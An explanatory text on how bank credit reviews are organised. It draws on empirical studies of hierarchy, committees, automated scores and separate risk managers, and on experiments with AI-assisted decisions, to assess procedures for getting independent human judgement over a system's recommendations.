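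A bank that doubled its lending without hiring reviewers would have to wait longer for the answer. Even if its default rate were flat after six months, most of the new loans would not have had time to default.

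## How do rank and group decisions affect a credit review?

A bank that does not trust one hurried reviewer can require a second signature or send the case to a committee, but the reviewers often differ in rank. A credit analyst may depend on the countersigning manager for an appraisal or a promotion, and then has to consider what the manager will think as well as the borrower's accounts.

### Yes men

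*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why an employee may agree with a superior without being timid or wanting to flatter. Firms often cannot measure the quality of someone's work, so they rely on the superior's opinion of it. A manager who wants to know whether an analyst has studied a borrower can compare the analyst's conclusion with her own. This rewards work, since two people who study the same borrower carefully should usually reach similar conclusions. But an analyst who has heard the manager praise the borrower can also do well by reporting that the borrower is sound, whatever the accounts show.

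When an analyst defers to a manager, the manager loses a second opinion without noticing, because an independent analyst who agreed with her would hand in the same report. Suppose she thinks a borrower is 80% likely to be sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. If an analyst who is right 80% of the time independently reaches a favourable view, the manager's odds should rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the analyst would have agreed with her anyway, the report adds no information and she should stay at 80%.

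If the manager and the analyst see the same automated recommendation, the analyst can infer what the manager probably expects without knowing anything about her. A bank that checks only whether its analysts are working can therefore unintentionally pressure them to agree with the system.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep its staff honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimal contract can lead a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully. Performance pay therefore does not have to produce conformity, although a manager's annual appraisal is much cruder than an optimal contract.

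### Approvers who do not know the loan officer

Even an honest report loses some of its value as it moves up the hierarchy. Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, examined the files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. A loan officer collected objective and subjective information about each company. The objective information came from the company's audited accounts, which the bank converted into ratings by formula. For the subjective information, the officer interviewed and visited the company, then graded such things as the professionalism of its management from 1 to 7.

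Before the loan officer started, the bank's credit manual had determined which of five levels would approve the credit. At level 1, which covered 27% of the companies, the officer decided alone. Files for the other companies went up to a more senior person.

Approvers at levels 3 to 5 relied much more on the objective information, and much less on the officer's grades, than approvers at levels 1 and 2. Each increase of 0.01 standard deviations in a company's objective score was associated with about 0.8% more additional credit at the higher levels than at the lower ones. For the subjective score, the figure was about 0.7% less. The pattern remained when Liberti and Mian compared companies with the same loan officer, so it was not due to better officers handling the cases that stayed at the lower levels.

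The change appeared abruptly between levels 2 and 3, which seniority alone does not explain. Approvers at level 2 always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, while those at levels 4 and 5 never did. At level 3, 17 companies had an approver in the officer's branch and 37 had one elsewhere, and the approvers in the same branch gave much more weight to the officer's grades. This comparison covers only 54 companies, but another result supports it. Approvers outside the officer's branch discounted the grades less when the officer had been with the bank for at least seven years.

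Liberti and Mian doubt that officers distorted their grades, because a superior in the same branch would then also have had reason to discount those grades. Approvers more likely struggle to interpret an opinion from someone they do not know. A colleague can better interpret an officer's grade of 5 for professionalism after seeing what that officer considers a 3.

The bank's approvers did not receive an automated recommendation, but a credit score, like an audited figure, can be read without knowing the person who collected the data. A distant approver who receives a poor score and an unfamiliar officer's good impression of the owner will probably give the impression little weight. An officer who expects this has less reason to form an impression or to write it down.

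### An extra layer of managers in India

Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults between companies approved at high and low levels of the bank, but Argentina's 2001 economic crisis made defaults a poor measure of how good the original decisions were. Data from an Indian bank give better evidence on whether the lost information was worth having.

Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, studied a state-owned bank with about 2,000 branches from 1999 to early 2006. The bank added a layer of management, headed by a more senior manager, to any branch whose deposits and loans stayed above a threshold for eight quarters in a row. It removed a layer from branches that stayed below. About 500 branches gained or lost a layer.

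The study covered only new individual customers who borrowed less than 500,000 rupees (about $11,000). Junior managers could approve these loans before and after the change, but in a branch with an extra layer of management, a senior manager could overrule them.

| | Effect of one extra layer |
|---|---|
| Total new lending | −9.9% |
| Average size of a loan | −5.4% |
| Share of borrowers at least 60 days late within a year | up 1.0 percentage point, from an average of 5.0% |
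| Share of money lent that was at least 60 days late | up 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 4.2% |
| Return on the money lent | down 1 percentage point, from an average of 7.0% |

After the reorganisation, the branches lent less and their loans performed worse. Greater caution among senior managers would not explain both changes, because it should have made the remaining loans safer. Loan sizes also became more alike, which Skrastins and Vig interpret as a sign that the branches knew less about how their customers differed. They cannot tell whether junior managers gathered less information or failed to pass it on. Branches had to grow to qualify for an extra layer, but lending and repayment had not started to change in the two quarters before the reorganisation, so the results do not seem to continue an earlier trend.

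The extra layer of management did significantly less damage in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, presumably because a junior manager whom a senior one can overrule finds it harder to earn a bribe. Upgraded branches could also approve larger loans themselves, which relieved the regional offices of some work. Skrastins and Vig think the bank as a whole probably gained, although the additional large loans did not make up for what the branches lost on small ones.

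### Ratings that anticipate a correction

The Argentine loan officers seem to have reported honestly, though the people who received their reports could not fully use them. Loan officers at six Swiss retail banks, however, changed their reports because they knew someone would check them. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, analysed 10,568 ratings of small businesses that 580 loan officers proposed between 2006 and 2013.

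A computer model rated each client from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (safest). It combined a score based on the client's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about the quality of the client's management and the outlook for the business. The officer could then raise or lower the rating. Officers had to state a reason for the change, but the banks accepted reasons as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

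About 78% of the ratings then needed the approval of a credit officer, who could correct them. The loan officers knew in advance which ratings would need approval. They also wanted good ratings more than the credit officers did, because their pay or career prospects depended partly on how much they lent.

Loan officers proposed significantly better ratings when a credit officer had to approve them. The credit officers expected this and partly reversed it. With experience, loan officers learned to inflate the parts of the rating that credit officers were least able to check. Brown and colleagues found that, overall, the credit officers' approval did not make the ratings more informative.

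Once exaggeration is common, an honest rating puts the client at a disadvantage. Suppose most loan officers add one notch to every rating, and the credit officer, who can't tell which ones do, takes one notch off every rating. A client who deserves a 6 then gets a 6 if the loan officer writes 7, but only a 5 if the loan officer writes 6, so an honest loan officer has to start exaggerating to get the client a fair rating.

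Whether a rating needed approval depended on the officer's rank and on how much the bank stood to lose. Three of the banks required approval for more than 90% of ratings, and two required it for almost none. Differences between banks and clients may therefore account for part of the gap. The corrections are harder to explain this way, because credit officers would have had no reason to lower the ratings systematically if they had thought them accurate.

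Brown and colleagues also mention two ways a second check can weaken the first when both people want the same thing. The first reviewer may leave the work to the second. Supervision can also discourage people who would have worked conscientiously without it, which the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld called the hidden cost of control. Neither problem was visible at the Swiss banks, where loan officers were just as likely to use their discretion when a rating needed approval, though their input was less reliable.

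### What a second reviewer adds

The case for the four-eyes principle depends on the second reviewer noticing what the first missed. Suppose each of two reviewers, working alone, catches 60% of wrong recommendations.

| How the two work | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|
| Each examines the case independently | 84% |
| The second copies the first | 60% |
| Each relies on the other and catches only 35% | 58% |

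In the first row, each reviewer misses 40%, so both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In the last row, both miss 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. Two reviewers who rely on each other can therefore miss more than one careful reviewer working alone, even though both sign the file. They match the single reviewer when each of them catches about 37%.

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. They may catch fewer, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are difficult and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 99% of the easy errors and 51% of the difficult ones, or 75% in total. A second reviewer with different knowledge, such as someone who has met the borrower, adds more than an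 equally skilled reviewer who reads the same memorandum as the first.

Relying on a colleague to catch an error can be rational. In the earlier example of the override threshold, a reviewer gained 2 from correcting an error and lost 1 to the trouble of overriding, for a net gain of 1. Now suppose that the reviewer gains the 2 no matter who stops the error, and that a colleague will catch 60% of the errors that reach them. Saying nothing then brings an average gain of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, with no paperwork, so the reviewer does better to leave even an error they are certain of to the colleague.

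The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested whether a second person reduces automation bias in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). On simulated flight tasks, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automated aid had failed to report, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from it. Monitoring a cockpit is different from reading a credit file, but in both cases each person can assume that the other is checking the machine.

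Adding a reviewer also affects correct recommendations. Suppose 300 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers work independently, each catching 60% of the wrong recommendations and overriding 2% of the correct ones. In the last column, a missed error counts as ten times as harmful as a wrongful override.

| | Errors caught | Wrongful overrides | Wrong decisions after review | Harm if a missed error counts ten times |
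|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| One reviewer | 180 | 194 | 314 | 1,394 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 252 | 384 | 432 | 864 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 108 | 4 | 196 | 1,924 |

If all mistakes are equally bad, the bank should let the recommendation stand unless both reviewers object. If missed errors are much worse than other mistakes, either reviewer should be able to override the recommendation alone. A bank that requires two reviewers also needs to decide how to settle their disagreements, because that is the most important part of the rule.

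In lending, the four-eyes principle requires both reviewers to sign off on a loan, so disagreements usually end in refusal. When the system wrongly recommends approval, either reviewer can stop the loan, and together they catch 84% of these errors. When it wrongly recommends refusal, both reviewers must disagree with it to approve the loan, and they correct only 36% of these errors. Customers the system wrongly recommends refusing may therefore be worse off with two independent reviewers than with one.

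### A trial with Colombian credit committees

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) tested how an automated score changes a committee's work. They ran a randomised trial with BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans, averaging less than $1,300, to very small businesses. These customers have no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal.

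The loan officer takes the application to a committee that also includes the branch manager, who is the officer's superior, and one or two credit specialists. The committee can reject the loan or approve it, often for a different amount. If the members can't decide, they can send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager. Both options are expensive for the bank. A regional manager's basic wage is four to eight times a loan officer's, and each supervises 15 to 80 offices. But the committee has little reason to avoid referrals, since its members earn the same bonus on a loan whoever approves it.

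In 2010 the bank had a consulting firm build a model that estimated each applicant's probability of default. The model used information that loan officers already collected, so the score summarised the file without adding facts to it.

The trial lasted four months in eight urban branches. A research assistant sat in on the meetings, drew a random number at the start of each discussion and told the committee which of three procedures to follow. In the control group, the committee never saw the score. In one treatment group, it saw the score at the start. In the other, it made a provisional decision, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then change its mind.

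| | No score | Score shown at the start | Provisional decision, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Committee approved or rejected the loan | 89.0% | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Average time per application | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Share of decisions that were approvals | 99.7% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Issued loans in default after 12 months | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

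After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that the scores raised the share of applications that committees decided by 4.6 percentage points. Committees without scores left 11% of applications undecided, so the scores reduced that share by about 42%. Referrals to regional managers fell by almost half.

After adjustment, the committees spent about 16% more time on each application when they had the score, so they did not use it as a shortcut. The increase was concentrated in discussions that were already long, and both the extra time and the extra decisions came mainly from applications for larger loans. Longer discussions are not necessarily better, but if the score had merely distracted the committees, they would probably have spent more time on easy cases too.

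Committees that decided before seeing the score reached a provisional decision 3.9 percentage points more often than the control group reached a decision, and the difference grew to 5.2 points once they had seen the score. About 75% of the gain therefore came before they saw it. Afterward, they changed only 8 of their 523 provisional choices, and never from approval to rejection or the reverse. Seven times they approved a loan they had meant to refer to the regional manager, and once they referred a loan they had meant to approve.

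Paravisini and Schoar could not establish why expecting a score made committees more decisive. An earlier version of their study, *The Incentive Effect of IT* (2013), suggests that members cared about their reputation, because a score can reveal that a case they passed upwards was easy. A score may also protect the committee from blame if the loan later defaults, as the legislature's recommendation may have protected judges in Kentucky. That explanation fits the provisional decisions less well, since a committee that has not seen the score cannot know whether it will protect them.

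In the first month, the scores raised the share of decided cases by about 8 percentage points. By the third month, committees without a score were deciding just as often as those with one, apparently because they had learned to work out the score from the file.

This learning also makes it hard to detect an effect on defaults within the trial, and defaults did not differ significantly between the randomised groups. Paravisini and Schoar therefore compared the eight trial branches with eight similar branches that had no scores. Defaults in the trial branches fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the others, while the number of loans and the total amount lent did not change significantly. The fall was significant only at the 10% level, so it is weaker evidence than the results on decisions and effort.

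If defaults did fall, the committees must have used more than the score, because the borrowers' scores were no better than before. One explanation, suggested by the studies from Argentina and India, is that the score let the committees settle difficult cases they would otherwise have sent to a regional manager who had never met the borrower. Automation would then have kept decisions with the people who had the most soft information.

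The trial reveals much less about how committees handle a wrong recommendation. BancaMia's score estimated the probability of default without recommending approval or refusal, and its committees were under no pressure to follow it. The researchers planted no false scores, so the trial can't show how often committees would catch one. Loan officers had already turned away weak applicants or told them to ask for less, so the committees approved nearly every application and mainly decided how much to lend. A corporate credit committee that has to accept or reject a proposed rating on a large loan has a harder job.

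It is also unclear whether committees should change their minds so rarely. A committee that has already decided may avoid being misled by a bad score, but it will also ignore a score that could have corrected its mistake. At BancaMia this did little harm, because the score contained only information the committee could read for itself. A model with access to data from outside the file might deserve more attention.

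### Disagreement inside a committee

BancaMia's loan officers sat on the committee with their own superior, so Prendergast's theory applies to the discussion as well as to written reports. An officer who has doubts about a borrower may wait to hear what the branch manager thinks. The trial measured the committees' joint decisions, so its results do not show how often one member deferred to another.

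Members also have a reason to hide disagreement from outsiders. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Bauke Visser and Otto Swank model a committee whose members care about the decision and about appearing well informed. Well-informed people tend to reach the same conclusion, so an open split suggests that at least one member was poorly informed. The members therefore argue in private and present a united front. If a credit committee behaves this way, its minutes will record unanimous approval whether or not anyone objected, and a manager reading them cannot tell an obviously sound case from one that nearly failed.

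A committee may also deceive itself. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people who dislike thinking about bad prospects, and concludes that denial spreads through a group when one person's denial harms the others. This might happen in a credit committee whose members share a bonus that depends on how their loans perform. A member who ignores the warning signs in a large loan worsens everyone's prospects, which gives the others more reason to ignore them too.

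Some banks have instead given the decision to one person. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, by Qian, Strahan and Yang, studied reforms in 2002 and 2003, when many Chinese banks delegated authority to individual loan officers. The banks' internal risk ratings then became better predictors of how loans turned out. One likely reason is that an officer who is solely responsible for a decision cannot leave the work to others. However, the reforms followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and other changes in banking at that time may have contributed.

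The ratings also predicted outcomes better when the loan officer had worked longer with the branch president who approved the loan. Liberti and Mian similarly found that distant approvers gave more weight to the opinions of long-serving officers. A bank that rotates its staff to prevent collusion loses some of this familiarity, and its approvers may rely more on the score.

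## Which review procedures produce independent judgement?

BancaMia's committees almost never changed a decision they had made before seeing the score. Asking for a judgement first is one of several ways to change how a reviewer handles a single case. All of them take time, and a reviewer under pressure can comply with any of them without thinking independently.

### A judgement before the recommendation

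In one procedure, the reviewer studies the case and records a decision before seeing the recommendation, and may then revise it. Public agencies usually show an official the system's assessment first, to confirm or change. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 members of the Spanish public to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each case, and in the last one its rating contradicted the witness statements.

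| Share who judged the last case correctly | Judgement first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the AI's wrong rating, then lost most of their advantage. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, only about 30% of each group corrected all three of the AI's wrong ratings.

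In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, but another 67 settled on "medium". An override rate would count those 67 as disagreeing with the AI, even though their answer was also wrong.

A reviewer's recorded first judgement may be more useful to a bank than the final one. If the reviewer later abandons a correct view, someone else can still find it in the file and compare it with the recommendation. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an external auditor or a committee should settle any differences between the two.

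Experts seem to hold on to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and the other eight had to make a provisional diagnosis first.

| | AI shown immediately | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
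| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |

*For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

Making a provisional diagnosis reduced agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right. Since the AI was right about 94% of findings, this did not improve overall accuracy, though the study was too small to detect modest differences. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

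A bank should therefore not let the analyst decide when a disagreement needs a second opinion. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives another reason. Among 27 participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. Research reviewed in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also finds that people often discount advice more when it is further from their own first judgement. An analyst may therefore be least willing to reconsider when the disagreement is largest.

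None of these participants risked a bonus or a promotion by disagreeing. The influence of early advice probably carries over to banks, since the advice also affected experts doing a familiar task. The effect was much weaker for findings that needed urgent care, so analysts may resist it better on loans they regard as important. But an analyst whose manager dislikes disagreement can guess the system's rating and record that as an independent view, and analysts who know the system well will often guess correctly.

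The procedure took the radiologists no extra time because they already had to examine every X-ray. A bank whose reviewers spend a minute on each file would have to pay for more reviewing time, even if it had assumed they were already reading the files.

### Prompts that force deliberation

Cognitive forcing functions are interface features that make people stop and think before they can accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI advised them, but it picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

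One forcing design showed the advice only when participants clicked a button. Another required them to answer before seeing the advice, and the third made them wait 30 seconds. A comparison group saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

| Share who identified the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
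| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of participants who found the right answer when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people without AI. It did not significantly improve results overall. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. The researchers did not report testing this difference, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes the designs as reducing reliance on correct advice.

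This trade-off would matter more in a bank, where errors are rarer. If 3% of recommendations were wrong and the effects were the same, forcing would prevent about 0.6 missed errors per 100 cases and add about 4.9 wrongful overrides. It would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than eight times as much harm as a wrongful override. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest prompts only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

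Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-generated plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group got no prompt.

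People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those asked to consider changing a step in the plan, but none of the prompts did significantly better than having no prompt. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was associated with less accurate feedback. The abstract's claim that this prompt reduced overreliance most effectively therefore depends on a comparison with another prompt. Participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, although it had the highest rate of overreliance, so a bank should not choose prompts by asking staff which they like.

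Training people to use similar techniques without AI has also had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a trial in which trained mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, and another study in which training did not reduce medical students' errors.

These effects would probably be weaker under pressure, because a prompt works only if people make an effort to answer it. A loan officer can spend a 30-second wait answering email. At 300 files a day, the waits would also take up 150 minutes that reviewers might better spend reading.

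### Explanations that a reviewer can check

An explanation can help a reviewer find an error, but it can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. In one study it cites, by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Explanations and sources both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

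Buçinca's figures show that people can do badly when given advice with an explanation, but no group received advice without one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) compared full, partial and no explanations in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with a number on each link. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most. Partial explanations, which left participants to work out the rest, helped less but were better than none.

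The difference may be how easily people could check the answers. Anyone can add up the numbers along a path, and an explanation that shows the sum makes a mistake easier to find. An analyst can likewise check a credit tool's output if it gives debt as 3.2 times earnings and cites the pages of the accounts, but can only agree or disagree with a description such as "experienced management and a stable outlook". Banks should therefore ask suppliers for references to source documents before they ask for more explanatory text.

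A reference still supports only the rating the system chose. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing designs for explaining only the machine's own decision. A credit-rating tool could instead list the evidence for both a better and a worse rating, so that the analyst has to compare the two.

An analyst who is under pressure to agree and has to justify the decision can also paste in the tool's explanation without checking it, and the file will look better documented than it would have without the explanation.

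### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

Allegheny County required written reasons only for overrides. The Catalan prison system has a similar imbalance in its use of RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Agudo and colleagues report that an official who changes a rating needs someone else to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. The extra step may contribute to this, but the figure alone cannot show that.

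A bank can remove the imbalance by requiring the same reasons for every decision. There is little direct evidence on whether this improves reviews, but the override threshold model shows what it could do. If accepting a recommendation costs the reviewer *a*, an override is worthwhile when

p > (C + k − a) / (B + C).

Only the difference between *k* and *a* matters. For the reviewer in the earlier example (B = 2, C = 1, k = 1), the threshold was 67%. If *k* is entirely the work of writing reasons, and accepting requires the same work, then a = 1 and the threshold falls to 33%. Reading a file also becomes twice as valuable to the reviewer, who can now justify spending almost two minutes on it instead of 58 seconds.

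However, writing reasons for 300 decisions a day, at two minutes each, would take ten hours, a third of the five reviewers' working time in the earlier example. A quicker option is to ask for reasons in a random fifth of cases, whichever way the reviewer decided. The expected costs of accepting and overriding are then both 0.2, the threshold is still 33%, and the writing takes two hours. The bank would not have written reasons for most overrides, though, and it may need them for other purposes.

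Requiring equal paperwork for either decision cannot remove a manager's displeasure, which is also part of *k*. A hurried reviewer can write "consistent with the financials" on every file, much as Swiss loan officers could cite "bank-specific reasons". It is better to ask reviewers which fact in the documents most strongly contradicts their decision. That is harder to answer without reading them, although a reviewer could get software to write that answer too.

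### Sending only uncertain cases to people

Selective escalation lets reviewers concentrate on cases the system marks as uncertain, as with the yellow light in German banks. In an invented example, a bank has 10,000 recommendations, 300 of them wrong, and 200 hours of reviewers' time. The system marks 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these contain half of the errors. Reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of these cases, compared with 72 seconds each if they reviewed all 10,000.

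| Files reviewed | Minutes per file | Errors in these files | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1.2 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| The 1,000 uncertain files | 12 | 150 | 60% | 90 |

Because 15% of the recommendations in the uncertain files are wrong, reviewers can also override them on evidence less than a fifth as strong as they would need if they saw every file.

But even perfect reviewers would leave 150 errors in place, because they would never open the files that contain them. The man with the severance pay would have been one of these cases, because the system could not detect that something was missing. Barot points out that review based on alerts works only if the system identifies every risky situation. Some designs use another algorithm to choose between human and automated decisions, but that algorithm can also be wrong.

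Pressure can also keep a case from being escalated to a reviewer. When the queue grows, a manager can shorten it by narrowing the range of scores that count as uncertain. Loan officers who control the data can change an entry to turn a yellow light green, as staff at the European bank did to get past its cut-off.

A bank can limit the damage by also sending reviewers every loan above a certain size and a random sample of the cases where the system reports high confidence. The sample would catch few errors, but it could reveal kinds of error that the system cannot detect.

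### A corporate loan under a redesigned review

These procedures can work together. Suppose a packaging manufacturer applies for an €8 million revolving credit facility. The bank grades borrowers from 1 (safest) to 10. Its software has already produced a rating and a draft memorandum, but the analyst cannot see either.

The analyst starts with the source documents: the audited accounts, the bank statements and the main customer contracts. For forensic mental health assessments, *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) similarly recommends controlling the order in which experts see information, because being aware of their biases is not enough to prevent them.

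The contracts show that one customer accounts for 45% of sales and can leave in eight months. The analyst records a provisional grade of 6, names this customer as the main risk and cites the relevant clause. The software locks the entry and then displays the system's rating of 4, with references to the documents the system used.

The analyst now has to explain the gap of two grades. The references show that the system used the accounts but not the contracts, so its grade could not reflect when the customer might leave. If the system had cited a guaranteed renewal in the contract that the analyst had overlooked, the analyst would have had good reason to move towards 4.

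When the first analyst's grade differs from the system's by two or more, the bank sends the case to a second analyst, who gets the same source documents but sees neither grade. Barot recommends this kind of blind evaluation where possible. The second analyst also grades the company 6. The credit committee receives all three grades with their reasons and decides whether to refuse the loan, charge more for it or make it conditional on a renewed contract.

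If the first analyst had also chosen 4, the case would still need attention, because the analyst and the system could both have missed the contract. Research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. The analyst should therefore explain matching grades too, and check whether the system had the document behind the main risk.

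A hurried analyst could complete every step without forming an independent view.

| Step | Complying in form only | A way to make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Read the documents | Open them, then skim for last year's conclusion | Withhold last year's grade as well as the new rating |
| Record a grade and the main risk | Choose a middle grade and write "economic conditions" | Require a risk specific to the borrower, with a page reference |
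| Explain a gap or a match | Paste in the system's explanation | Ask for the strongest evidence against the final grade |
| Refer a large gap | Record a grade within one point of the expected rating | Refer some small gaps and matches at random |

Random referrals also mean that the second analyst can't assume a file is disputed. If the bank finds an unusual number of gaps of exactly one grade, analysts may be avoiding referral.

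If recording and comparing grades takes 15 minutes, and a fifth of files need a 90-minute second reading, the redesigned review adds an average of 33 minutes per loan. The extra staff time is a small expense for an €8 million facility, but for a €5,000 consumer loan it could cost more than the errors it prevents, so the bank might use the full procedure on only a sample of those loans.

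## Which organisational arrangements protect reviewers who disagree?

Having analysts grade a borrower before they see the system's rating will not stop them worrying about giving a low grade if the person who reads it sets their bonus and wants the loan approved. An organisation can instead change who reviews the case, whom the reviewer answers to and what happens to a reviewer who disagrees.

### Risk managers outside the sales line

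Many banks pay loan officers for volume and send risky applications to a separate risk management department that has no sales targets. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) measured the effect of such a department using 76,372 mortgage applications to a major European bank from February 2008 to September 2011. The loan officers' pay depended on how much they lent. The risk managers earned a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them rather than the loan officers when too many loans defaulted.

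The bank's software calculated a customer rating from 1 (best) to 12 and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Loan officers could approve "green" applications alone, but "yellow" ones needed a risk manager's approval. Until April 2009 only loans above 100% of the property's value were yellow. In May 2009 the bank extended the rule to some smaller loans, mainly those for 90–100% of the value to customers rated 6 to 8.

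Yellow applications are riskier to begin with, so comparing all green loans with all yellow ones would be misleading. The rule allows two better comparisons. The first is between customers rated 5 and customers rated 6, who differ little, though from May 2009 only those rated 6 needed a risk manager's approval. The second is between the default rates of customers rated 6 before and after that date, since they had not needed this approval earlier.

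| Rating (loans for 90–100% of the value) | Defaulted within two years: loans before May 2009 | Defaulted within two years: loans from May 2009 | Risk manager needed from May 2009? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | No |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row, but fell most where risk managers became involved. Customers rated 6 began to default less often than those rated 5. After adjusting for other differences, Berg estimates that the risk managers reduced defaults by more than half. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015), the published article, repeats this result.

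Loan officers could have distorted the comparison by changing entries to keep bad applications green. Berg used the data they first entered to work out which applications should have gone to a risk manager. On that basis, the estimated reduction was 2.9 percentage points instead of 3.3, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

This arrangement counters the pressure to lend. It does less to counter the pressure to agree with software, because the risk managers were contradicting a colleague rather than a program. A bank that also wants them to challenge a model has to keep them independent of the team that built or bought the model.

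The main drawback is that the bank turns away customers who would have repaid their loans. In Berg's rough calculation, risk managers halve the default rate and prevent a third of the loans. If 5% of all applicants would have defaulted within two years, the rate is 2.5% among those who get a loan and 10% among those refused. Nine in ten of the refused customers would therefore have kept up their payments for at least two years.

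The bank expected to recover about 69% of the money on such loans after a default. At a 10% default rate, it would then lose about 3.1% of the amount lent over two years, compared with a margin of roughly 2%. On these figures the refusals saved money, but much less than the fall in defaults suggests.

Discussing the study in *Session on “Risk Management”*, the economist Robert DeYoung (2014) asks why the bank changed its rule in a downturn, when mortgage defaults were high, rather than during the preceding expansion. The rule may be worth its cost only in bad times. He also points out that the rule's effects on the bank's earnings, growth and turnover of loan officers are unknown.

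### Reviewers who have never met the client

One objection to independent reviewers is that they know less about the client than the loan officer does. At Berg's bank, the risk managers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants. They read electronic copies of the documents and emailed or phoned the loan officer with questions.

Risk managers reduced defaults, apparently because they were willing to act on facts the loan officer also had. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed refurbishing. Nobody had included the cost of the work, and their income would not have covered it. Unlike the loan officer, who had a reason to overlook this, the risk manager had a reason to refuse the loan.

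In his slides on the study, Berg compares risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives, and his presence was enough to discourage weak proposals. The risk managers likewise approved about 80% of the applications they saw.

Berg also checked whether greater experience could explain the result. Risk managers reduced defaults by about the same amount whether or not the loan officer was experienced. This makes experience a less likely explanation, although the risk managers may have had more time for each file or been better at reading it.

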